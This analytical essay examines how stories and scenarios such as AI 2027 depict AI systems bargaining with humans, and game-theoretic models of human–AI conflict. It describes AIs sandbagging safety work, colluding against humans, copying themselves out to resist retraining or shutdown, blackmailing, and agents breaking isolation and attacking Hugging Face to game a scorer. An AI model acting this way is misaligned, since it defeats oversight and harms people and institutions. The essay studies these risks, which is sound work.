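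Then a far more advanced species arrives, whose name translates as the Super Happy People. They have abolished their own suffering, and they regard human pain, especially children's, much as the humans regard baby-eating. They propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only young that are not yet conscious. Humans would lose pain and many unhappy emotions. To be fair to everyone, the Super Happy People would adopt some of the other species' values, and they and the humans would start eating infants that are not yet conscious.

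Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the one he labels "normal", humanity submits, and crowds on Earth wait for the change. In the "true" ending, the ship's Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity, stuns the captain and takes command. The crew flies to the colony system that links the meeting place to the other human worlds and makes its star explode. This cuts the only route to those worlds and kills any of the system's billions of people who cannot get out in time.

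Nobody in this story is lying or misinformed, and further talk would not help. The Super Happy People make concessions, though they would change humanity whether it agreed or not. The humans escape only by ending contact. Yudkowsky's labels for the endings show which one he prefers, but a reader could reasonably ask why a life without suffering is so bad that billions should die to prevent it.

"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is fan fiction about *My Little Pony*, a cartoon and toy line. A programmer named Hanna builds an AI, CelestAI, to run an online pony game and gives it the goal of satisfying human values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI offers people a procedure that destroys their brains and lets their minds continue as ponies in simulated worlds tailored to each person. Hanna has forbidden it to do this without consent, so it argues, tempts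 and arranges circumstances until people agree. As more people leave, the remaining societies break down and refusing becomes harder.

Eventually no humans remain outside, and CelestAI turns the Earth and then other star systems into computing hardware. Hanna also gave CelestAI a definition of "human", which it applies to life elsewhere. Aliens who fit the definition get the same offer as people on Earth, and CelestAI uses the others as raw material, however intelligent they are.

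People in "Friendship Is Optimal" bargain with CelestAI only over their own emigration, and by most measures they end up happy. The definition of "human" was never open to discussion, and aliens who fall outside it cannot bargain at all. This is the kind of genie story the commenter complained about, since everything depends on what Hanna wrote and the machine follows it faithfully. If the commenter is right, real developers could not do even as well as Hanna, because they could not make a superintelligent system care about ponies.

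### Realism by correction

AI Impacts, a research group, tries to make stories more realistic by exposing drafts to criticism. *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* describes the group's Vignettes Project, in which writers post short accounts of possible futures for others to comment on. The group particularly welcomes complaints that a story is unrealistic. It also keeps a list of relevant fiction, including mainstream entertainment, and rates how useful each work is to someone thinking about the future of AI. The rating, which AI Impacts calls "very rough and probably not consistent", combines realism, ease of reading and whether the work evokes a specific useful intuition.

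Commenters can catch technical errors, but they may share the writer's assumptions. A better check is to compare the story with what later happens. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" for a workshop on such vignettes. He predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and language models that reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post for Kokotajlo's next scenario, says he got everything right, then lists exceptions. The export controls came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected. The blog's owner, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the new scenario, so this is a friendly assessment, but the record is still impressive for a five-year forecast.

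Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the new scenario, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. They started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and began again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the governments, companies and AI systems, and took comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

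### The deals in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each of its AI models to help build the next. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check, so it came to treat honesty as a nuisance. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety work when they add random noise to it, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Their memo leaks to the press. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

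In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to have one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. In the last negotiation that humans conduct for themselves in this ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. He is losing the race, and his own researchers have shown him a frightening case for misalignment. The President turns the offer down after OpenBrain's leaders ask him why anyone would stop while winning.

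By 2028 Agent-5 is advising most senior American officials. Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because DeepCent-2 would do the same in its place. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrible weapons, and both countries hand their AI systems factories and armies.

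In 2029, at the suggestion of their AI systems, the American and Chinese governments agree to end the arms race and replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch as America ceremoniously replaces its chips. The treaty is a genuine compromise between the two AI systems, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, and Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans get in the way of its expansion, Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the rest. It stores scans of their brains and later keeps bioengineered, vaguely human creatures that sit in something like an office and approve of its work.

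In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, questions isolated copies about their research, and catches them contradicting one another. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model that has to reason in readable English. This model is misaligned too, but researchers can see how, and they use what they learn to train successors that have the intended goals. Meanwhile, diplomats from both countries discuss a pause, a joint project and an inspection agency. Their engineers think verification could work, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to appear to give in, so they do nothing.

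By June 2028 superintelligent advisers are steering both delegations at a summit. A month later DeepCent-2 secretly contacts its American counterpart, Safer-4, and admits that it cares nothing for China and would betray the Chinese population for little in return. Safer-4 answers that it is loyal to its American masters. The two then divide the resources of space roughly according to strength, with Safer-4 getting the larger share. DeepCent-2 doesn't mind what happens on Earth, and it will let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few extra percent of those resources.

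Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other, the same commitment problem that made Busman's sale in *R.U.R.* so risky. They agree to build a third AI, again named Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their deal, and chips that can run only that AI. A generous peace treaty between the United States and China serves as a decoy, and the inspections that verify the treaty also verify the secret deal. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AI systems have planned for years.

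In both endings, no humans take part in the negotiations. In the race ending, no human knows that the real deal exists. In the slowdown ending, a few Americans know about the deal and approve it, but an AI negotiates it, and the people of China lose their government under an agreement that nobody showed them. The slowdown ending goes better for humanity because one of the two AI negotiators happens to be loyal to some humans. Kokotajlo and his co-authors leave open whether the committee that controls Safer-4 ever gives up its power, and they stress that they are not recommending the slowdown ending.

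In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's follow-up to its own scenario, Steven Veld changes two assumptions: several American companies are close to the lead, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Kokotajlo concedes in a comment that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". Veld's Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies itself with their AI, and then offers itself to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. The two allies estimate that they have only about a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they approach Elara-3, an aligned American AI, and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the universe.

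The split gives the Chinese AI 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 and the people it serves the remaining 25%. The two misaligned AIs get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, would rather accept a small share than risk everything. This result is uncomfortable because it means an AI that cares about people is easier to blackmail. The parties again build a Consensus-1 to enforce the bargain. Veld was surprised to end up so close to the original. He isn't sure whether he has found "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or just lacked imagination, and he admits to taking Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. All three endings also come from one circle of writers, so they aren't independent evidence.

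### How it has aged, and who has read it

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, February 2026) finds that quantitative measures progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the story takes about eighteen months. Some individual forecasts came closer. In the scenario, AI agents score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a separate forum review, notes that a model reached 82% by the end of September.

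The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research did worse. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog attributes this to a bad starting estimate. After the scenario came out, the research organization METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, so the speed-up in early 2025 had probably been smaller than the forecasters assumed. The reply suggests the grade is therefore "arguably" too harsh. That is partly fair, but misjudging the present is also a forecasting error.

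The grade is useful evidence about the pace of AI progress but not much evidence about the endings, because no prediction for 2025 bears on whether two AI systems would make a secret pact in 2028. The scenario includes a warning that everything after 2026 is much less certain than what comes before. In November 2025 its writers added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

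Rodriguez and Cox, in their notes to a 2026 podcast episode, say that millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President J. D. Vance. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read it, though this doesn't show that it changed anything he did. Douthat had spoken to Kokotajlo earlier that month. The published transcript of their conversation, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), shows how hard it is to get away from older stories. One of Douthat's opening questions is when Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, will be fully operational.

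In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to prevent runaway acceleration of AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious alignment work. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, argues for the same kind of slowdown in Axios' *First look* (2026), with development spread over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." The important bargain in *AI 2040* is between human governments, which make it while they can still enforce it.

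### A story without a bargain

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares include a scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) in which the AI never offers humanity a deal. A company named Galvanic lets its new AI, Sable, work overnight on famous mathematical problems, using an enormous number of chips and a form of reasoning that people cannot read. Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants if humans couldn't change it, and it hides this conclusion. Later it copies itself out of the company, acquires money and gets people to work for it, many of whom don't know what they are working for. It releases a virus that causes cancers. Desperate for treatments, people give AI systems more and more computing power, and machines replace the workers who have died. Eventually Sable makes itself far more intelligent and no longer needs people.

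Sable does trade with individuals, paying wages and supplying cures. But it never presents demands to humanity, because revealing itself would only warn the people who could still shut it down. By the time it is strong enough to show itself, humans have nothing that it cannot take or make more cheaply. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would hold for nearly any superintelligence with goals of its own.

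Their view is compatible with most of *AI 2027*. Agent-5 bargains with DeepCent-2 because each controls an army and a large share of the world's chips, and a fight would damage both. It doesn't bargain with humans about survival either. Sable has no equal to bargain with. The two works therefore differ mainly over whether several AI systems of similar strength will exist at the critical moment. They largely agree that humans would have little to offer by then.

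### The objection from vivid detail

A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 by describing Linda, a bright, outspoken woman with a history of activism. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yudkowsky himself warned about the effect in "Burdensome Details", a 2007 essay on forecasting.

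The race ending needs roughly the following steps:

1. AI systems automate AI research within a few years.
2. The leading system turns out misaligned.
3. The evidence for this stays ambiguous.
4. The committee votes to continue.
5. The system makes its successor loyal to itself.
6. Nobody catches it.
7. The main Chinese system is misaligned as well.
8. The two systems reach an agreement.
9. Both governments accept the joint successor.
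10. The successor kills people instead of leaving them alone.

If each of the ten steps has a 90% chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 35% chance. At 80% per step, that falls to about 11%. A 90% chance is generous for a vote that the committee decides by 6–4. A reader who finds each page believable may think the ending is likely, when it is less likely than not even at 90% per step.

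This calculation applies to only one story, however. The other 65% includes futures in which AI systems take over by another route, perhaps without any deal between them, and futures in which they don't take over. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events will follow Sable's path. They compare the situation to a game against a much stronger chess player, whose moves you can't predict although you can predict that you will lose. This reply is sound if nearly all routes lead to the same outcome. But they have to establish that by argument, and the story about Sable, however gripping, cannot add to the case.

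Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true. He still thinks it is valuable to "game things out in detail" and offer specific hypotheses, even when any particular one is unlikely. *AI 2027* adds that writing out the whole picture forced its writers to notice questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. It compares writing the scenario to the American military's war games about Taiwan, and invites readers to write their own branches from wherever they think the story goes wrong.

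This is a good defence of writing scenarios, and the February grading shows that the promise to keep score was sincere. But the exercise helps ordinary readers less, because they see only the branches that survived and not the discarded drafts. The choice of branch can also mislead them. Veld thinks the treaty in his scenario could as easily have collapsed into a world war, and he says in a footnote that he let it hold largely because that future was easier to model.

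## Does the picture of a negotiation fit the way AI systems fail?

A negotiation needs identifiable parties, aims that last long enough to bargain over, something for each side to trade, and promises that somebody can keep. Writers supply all four, so readers easily overlook them. Data has one body, one name and a settled wish not to let Maddox take him apart, and he is still the same individual when he hears the ruling he asked for. A language model, by contrast, is a very large file of numbers. The company that owns it can run thousands of copies at once, retrain it to behave differently, or delete it, all without anyone's consent.

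### What a bargain would need

If a model runs as ten thousand copies, it is unclear whether an offer from one copy binds the rest. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein discuss how law might prevent a war between humans and machines, and they treat all AI systems as a single player. They say in a footnote that they cannot settle how to count AI systems. But they think the simplification may be accurate for the first human-level system, because copies with identical goals that can coordinate would act as one decision-maker. Both conditions could fail. Copies start out the same, but each then works on its own task, with its own instructions and record of events, so two of them may soon be pursuing different goals.

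The human side does not fit the picture of a negotiation well either. Under present law an AI system is its owner's property, so a company decides whether to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company benefits from that decision, while the system's retaliation could harm anyone. Nobody has the authority to sign an agreement for humanity, although a film can show a president or a council negotiating with the machines.

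It is hard to establish that an AI system has stable goals, because developers train its behaviour and can only infer its goals. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein describe, researchers trained an AI system to collect apples in a simple game with monsters, where it could also pick up shields for protection. When the researchers moved it to a version without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were useless. Anyone who had bargained with it based on its earlier behaviour would have been wrong about its goals.

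Retraining is a further difficulty, because a company that dislikes a system's aims can try to replace them. This makes many concessions pointless, since permission to pursue a goal is useless to a system that will have a different goal next month. Salib and Goldstein infer that a capable system would resist retraining for the same reason that it would resist shutdown. They cite tests in which researchers told models that systems with other goals would replace them, and some of the models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere. Those models acted covertly and proposed no terms. Anthropic's tests in which models tried to blackmail a fictional executive come closer to bargaining, since a blackmailer offers to hold back a threatened harm in exchange for compliance.

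An AI system today also has very little to trade, because its owner already has a right to all its work and any money it earns. It could still withhold effort by doing a task badly on purpose, or withhold information, such as what it has hidden. Humans have more to offer, especially computing power, which a system needs for nearly any goal.

The picture of a negotiation is weakest where it depends on promises. No court would enforce an AI system's contract, so a person who made a deal with one could break it without penalty, and the owner could confiscate whatever the system gained. The system's own promise may last only until the next round of training, which could change its aims. Even if its aims never changed, its promise would be hard to rely on if its power were growing, because it would make the promise while weak and have to keep it once strong.

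### The commitment problem in numbers

War between rational parties is puzzling because fighting destroys things they could have divided. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to a risky and costly war. He found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach it. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent them. The other is the commitment problem, which Busman's proposed sale in *R.U.R.* ran into.

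Suppose humans and machines are competing for a resource, such as a country's data centres and power stations, that yields 100 units of value a year. If they fight, each side loses 10 units and the winner takes everything that remains. Humans are still stronger and would win with probability 0.8.

If only one year matters, fighting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to the humans and 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to the machines. Peace leaves the full 100 to divide. Any split that gives humans between 70 and 90 therefore beats fighting for both sides.

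In a second year, the resource yields another 100, but the machines have grown, and humans would win a fight with probability only 0.2. If humans fight in the first year, the winner takes the yield of both years, so fighting is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to humans. If they wait, the machines can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a fight in the second year and will not settle for less. By waiting, humans can get at most 100 in the first year and 30 in the second, or 130 in total, so they do better to attack at once.

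| Outcome over two years | Humans | Machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| The best deal for humans that the machines would keep | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| A deal that both would prefer to fighting now | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The deal in the last row fails because, in the second year, it requires the machines to leave 60 for the humans and take 40 when they could expect 70 from a fight. The machines might offer the deal sincerely in the first year, but the humans would still be right not to rely on it.

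The example leads to conflict because the balance of power shifts so fast, even though nobody is cruel or mistaken. Waiting would be no worse for humans than attacking if they expected to keep at least a 0.4 chance of winning in the second year, or if each side lost at least 20 by fighting. But an owner usually loses little by shutting down an AI system, and an early attack is more attractive when there is less to lose from fighting.

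Fearon's point about private information applies here too. The example assumes that both sides know the odds, but they would find it hard to agree on the odds if the AI system concealed its abilities. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems partly for this reason.

Fearon was writing about states, and his argument fits them with fewer adjustments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies it to governments racing to build superintelligence. A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable has the same reason to strike early, and it is clear who the parties are. The AI systems in *AI 2027* avoid the problem by building a third system to enforce their treaty, but nobody has shown that this would work.

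### Contracts instead of a treaty

Salib and Goldstein think law could change these incentives. In their model, each side can either "attack", which means trying to disempower or destroy the other permanently, or "ignore", which means pursuing its own aims. For humans, attacking includes shutting a system down or retraining it, so a company could start the war by doing what it regards as routine maintenance. The company would have good reason to replace or retrain a system that shares 40% of its goals, since one that shares 80% would be worth much more.

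| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0; humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which only their order matters, not their exact size. If the other side ignores you, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

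Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help in this model, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted, which is close to what Data wins at his hearing, works a little better. With some payoffs, it gives AI systems 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get from a war, and leaves humans with 3,500. But the arrangement fails after a small change in the payoffs. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which leaves them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI systems. If humans do ignore them, the AI systems do best to attack. Humans also lose something whenever they honour the right, so AI systems have reason to expect them to stop.

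Salib and Goldstein propose to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They have ordinary sales in mind, in which an AI system might, for example, supply a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both parties gain from it. Salib and Goldstein don't expect humans and AI systems to sign a contract against destroying each other, since a serious breach would leave no court to hear the case.

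In the model, each sale is worth 3 to each side, and they can trade indefinitely as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 sales, each has earned more than 5,000, the most it could have won by attacking. Each side would now lose more from war than it would gain, because war ends the trade.

Trade could also prevent an early attack in the two-year example above. If peaceful trade added more than 20 to the second year's yield and humans could keep all of the addition, waiting would be worth more than 150 to them, and they would have no reason to attack early. But the machines would be stronger by the time the two sides divided the gains, so humans might not be able to keep them.

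Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but the traders were all humans who had roughly equal abilities and could not copy themselves.

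### Where the peace could break down

Contract rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked should attack too. The less the trade is worth, the more trust peace requires. If the trade is worth a total of 10,000 to each side, a side does better by trading when it thinks the other is more than about 17% likely to trade too. If the trade is worth 5,100, that threshold rises to about 91%.

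They deal with time too hastily. The model counts a sale in the distant future as equal to one today, and they say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. But if a party values each round 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of sales at 3 each is worth only 3,000 now, and no number of rounds will bring it to 5,000. A one-in-a-thousand risk of attack in every round would have much the same effect. The numbers are only illustrative, and real trade might be far more lucrative. Still, the conclusion holds only if the parties are patient, and it is hard to know whether an AI system with unfamiliar aims would be.

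A much stronger party may not need to trade, but Salib and Goldstein argue that it could still gain from trade because of comparative advantage. Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she does better to pay Betty $300 for it and spend the half hour earning $500. Similarly, an AI system whose only aim was to find prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, to save its computing time for finding primes.

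Trade protects humans only if keeping them alive doesn't use up whatever the machine is short of. People can live without computer chips, but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage also shows only that trading can be better than not trading, not that it is better than taking. Alice hires Betty partly because the law would stop her from seizing Betty's house. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights make no difference if a machine is strong enough to win with almost no losses: "We are dead either way." This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about Sable. The two pairs disagree mostly about how long AI systems would remain strong enough to be dangerous but too weak to win easily.

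Rights could also shorten that period, since an AI system with property can buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, and would not let AI systems reproduce freely. They admit that a system able to coordinate with many copies of itself might lose its incentive to cooperate. Their argument depends heavily on these restrictions, but if humans can enforce them, they already have much of the control that rights seemed necessary to make up for. The proposal is most plausible for a system that could break the rules but would seriously harm its own interests by doing so.

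Salib and Goldstein believe theirs is the first formal model of conflict between humans and human-level AI systems. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on their model, finds almost no others. Salib and Goldstein note that different starting payoffs would produce a different game, which might be easier to escape, so it would be a mistake to treat the prisoner's dilemma as an established fact about AI.

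### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

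As in uprising stories, the agents talked in secret, organized and attacked a human institution. One agent greeted the discovery of the message board with "We've found other agents!" But their apparent motive was much narrower. Many of the agents had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier described the aim as stealing solutions.

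METR's core findings do not include the agents making demands of OpenAI or Hugging Face, or declaring a side. The closest finding is that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", which METR gives as one reason they joined an attack they recognized as unethical and outside their task. When agents considered altering the records of their own work, all the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the scorer, not people.

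There seems to have been nothing to negotiate. Hugging Face had no power over the scores, and OpenAI could not have given out passing marks without making the test meaningless.

The agents were not quite a single party either. One assigned work to hundreds of others, but the agents also duplicated work and sometimes fell into conflict. At least one refused to take part. In the comments on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader treats this agent as a hero, asking for its name so that people can honour and remember it.

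The agents did put pressure on one another. Some recruited agents that were low on budget to run experiments for the group, though these experiments could ruin the recruits' own attempts. A number of agents crashed or ended their runs this way. This is nearly the reverse of the usual story, in which a machine wants above all to go on existing. Some of these agents no longer expected to pass, so they may have seen little to lose, but they appear to have put a score ahead of continuing to run.

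METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit also excluded whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. The evidence about motive is therefore good for this incident but a weak guide to future ones.

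Salib and Goldstein class today's systems as too weak for genuine strategic competition, because an owner can switch off a model like GPT-4 instantly. This assumes that someone will notice a reason to do so. OpenAI raised a doubt about that assumption when it said, in a presentation that METR cites, that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic has described similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Cheating on a task is a much less dramatic aim than independence, but it still led to a real break-in at Hugging Face. A person who expected AI systems to state their demands first would have had no warning of the break-in.

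### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky objected to reasoning about AI from films long before these incidents. He opens his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* by complaining that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he hears about is *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for writing fiction.

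Selection is the more serious problem, because a playwright needs a machine that can speak, want something and be refused. Plays in which AI systems state their grievances are therefore no evidence that real systems will state theirs, however many such plays there are. The July agents, whose behaviour centred on how a computer program marked their work, would be a difficult subject for a film.

Yudkowsky's essay anticipates the obvious reply that science-fiction writers have already put effort into imagining the future, so we may as well use what they came up with. Others thought the dismissal of fiction had gone too far. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) quotes Jim Fehlinger, who complained that some committed futurists had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an "irrational" way to reason about the future. Philosophers and economists, after all, regularly reason from invented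 cases.

The two-year contest over data centres and Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are also fictional, and nobody has measured the 0.8 chance of defeating the machines. The example is useful because a reader can change the later chance from 0.2 to 0.4 and see the reason for an early attack disappear. A play can't be adjusted like that, but it can draw attention to a mechanism before anyone has worked out the theory. Čapek's 1920 play showed two sides with no safe way to make an exchange, seventy-five years before Fearon's paper.

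Read as thought experiments, negotiation stories can support conditional claims, such as that an honest offer may not prevent a war if one side will soon be much stronger and cannot make a binding promise. This reasoning applies to states as well as robots, and it doesn't depend on whether Rossum's factory is realistic. But the belief that AI systems will present their demands before they act is a prediction about how real systems behave, and a script's need for dialogue is no reason to accept it.

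## What do the stories leave out?

Writers telling a story about a machine with a grievance have little reason to mention the electricity it uses or the people who labelled its training data. Critics of AI fiction have complained about such omissions for years. Most of the omissions are real, but the best-known research on them relies on interviews and close reading, so it is better evidence of which omissions bother experts than of how common they are.

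### Experts and close readers

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in fields such as computing, literature and education. In the summer of 2020, they asked which AI stories were common, who told them and which were missing. The interviewees complained that stories went to extremes, showing AI as either a menace or the cure for everything. One scientist said Hollywood had only two AI plots, the Terminator story and the Pinocchio story, in which a machine such as Star Trek's Data wants to be human.

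The same scientist suggested replacing "AI" with "software" in a story to see whether it still makes sense. A hearing on whether software may resign sounds absurd, while a story about software that sends police to the wrong house still makes sense. But the test relies on the assumption that software could never be anything like Data, which the judge at his hearing was unwilling to make.

Several interviewees wanted what one called "boring stories". AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms and postal depots, where storytellers seldom spend time. Over half of the interviewees brought up art and creativity, others mentioned care for the elderly or plant-based meat, and one wished for a phone with a "zen setting". Many of the omissions they named were benefits of AI rather than harms.

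Chubb and her co-authors acknowledge that their study's main limitation is that it records what experts believe about stories and doesn't examine the stories themselves. Almost all the interviewees thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for people as "absolute nonsense" because systems could only do narrow tasks. Language models have since made that description obsolete. This weakens the claim that stories about very powerful AI are a distraction, which depended partly on a forecast that now looks wrong, but it doesn't affect the case for everyday stories.

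In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), Walton examines stories, mostly short fiction from the previous ten years, and finds that writers have mostly ignored how machine learning works and what people decide in the process. Machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, typically starts with a network of random numbers. A program measures how far the network's output is from what the developers want, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People choose the data, the goal and the eventual use. Walton finds that writers instead continue to ask whether a machine can feel or love, or whether it will rebel. Hugh Howey's 2018 story "Machine Learning", for example, is about robots who build a space elevator and rebel.

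Some authors use the vocabulary of machine learning but leave out the problems it describes. Researchers worry that they can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, and in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) a scientist wants to open up the robot Klara for much the same reason. But Klara narrates the book, reflecting on her motives and describing them clearly, so she is opaque only in the way a person is.

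Walton argues more broadly that many harms from AI have no counterpart in human behaviour, so a plot modelled on a human revolt cannot convey them. Walton compares science fiction to a charming, half-retired expert who no longer keeps up and corrects people who do. The argument is persuasive about the stories Walton discusses, but Walton also names fourteen short stories, along with the television series *Black Mirror*, that deal with "the algorithm" or "the platform" and what it does to people. Without a count of all recent AI stories, it is hard to know whether fourteen is a lot. Walton also allows that ChatGPT might change the genre before the essay appeared.

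A third approach sorts narratives by type. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, call a narrative "strong" if it gives AI human or superhuman faculties, and "weak" if it deals with existing systems and their effects. Both types appear in fact and in fiction. Steven Soderbergh's film *Kimi* (2022), a thriller about voice assistants and surveillance, is a weak narrative. A strong one made the news that year, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Bory and his co-authors want public debate to centre on weak narratives.

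Their scheme is useful for sorting stories, but it treats every existing system as limited to a narrow task, which was already a strained description of chatbots in 2024. It also implies that a story about machines escaping control should be classed as fantasy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were existing systems with a petty aim and no need of human faculties, so an accurate account of them would count as a weak narrative even though it describes a loss of control.

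### Owners, workers and data

Companies appear in these works. A commercial firm makes the robots in *R.U.R.*, Blue Gamma sells the digients in Chiang's novella, and OpenBrain leads the race in *AI 2027*. But once the machines have a will of their own, the owner usually becomes a victim or a bystander, and the story no longer deals with who profited.

According to Kane, in *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong* (2026), the Harvard historian's book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* addresses what robot-apocalypse stories skip, which is how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. Lepore's answer is that the machines belong to corporations owned by people nobody elected.

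The usual plot doesn't easily fit a case like that of RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords gave the software private data about their leases and that its recommendations helped them keep rents high. RealPage denied breaking the law. If the allegation is right, the software did what customers paid for, and the tenants had no machine to fight or bargain with. Chubb's interviewees noticed that designers and operators are often invisible in science fiction. Their absence makes it easy to blame a machine for a decision that people made.

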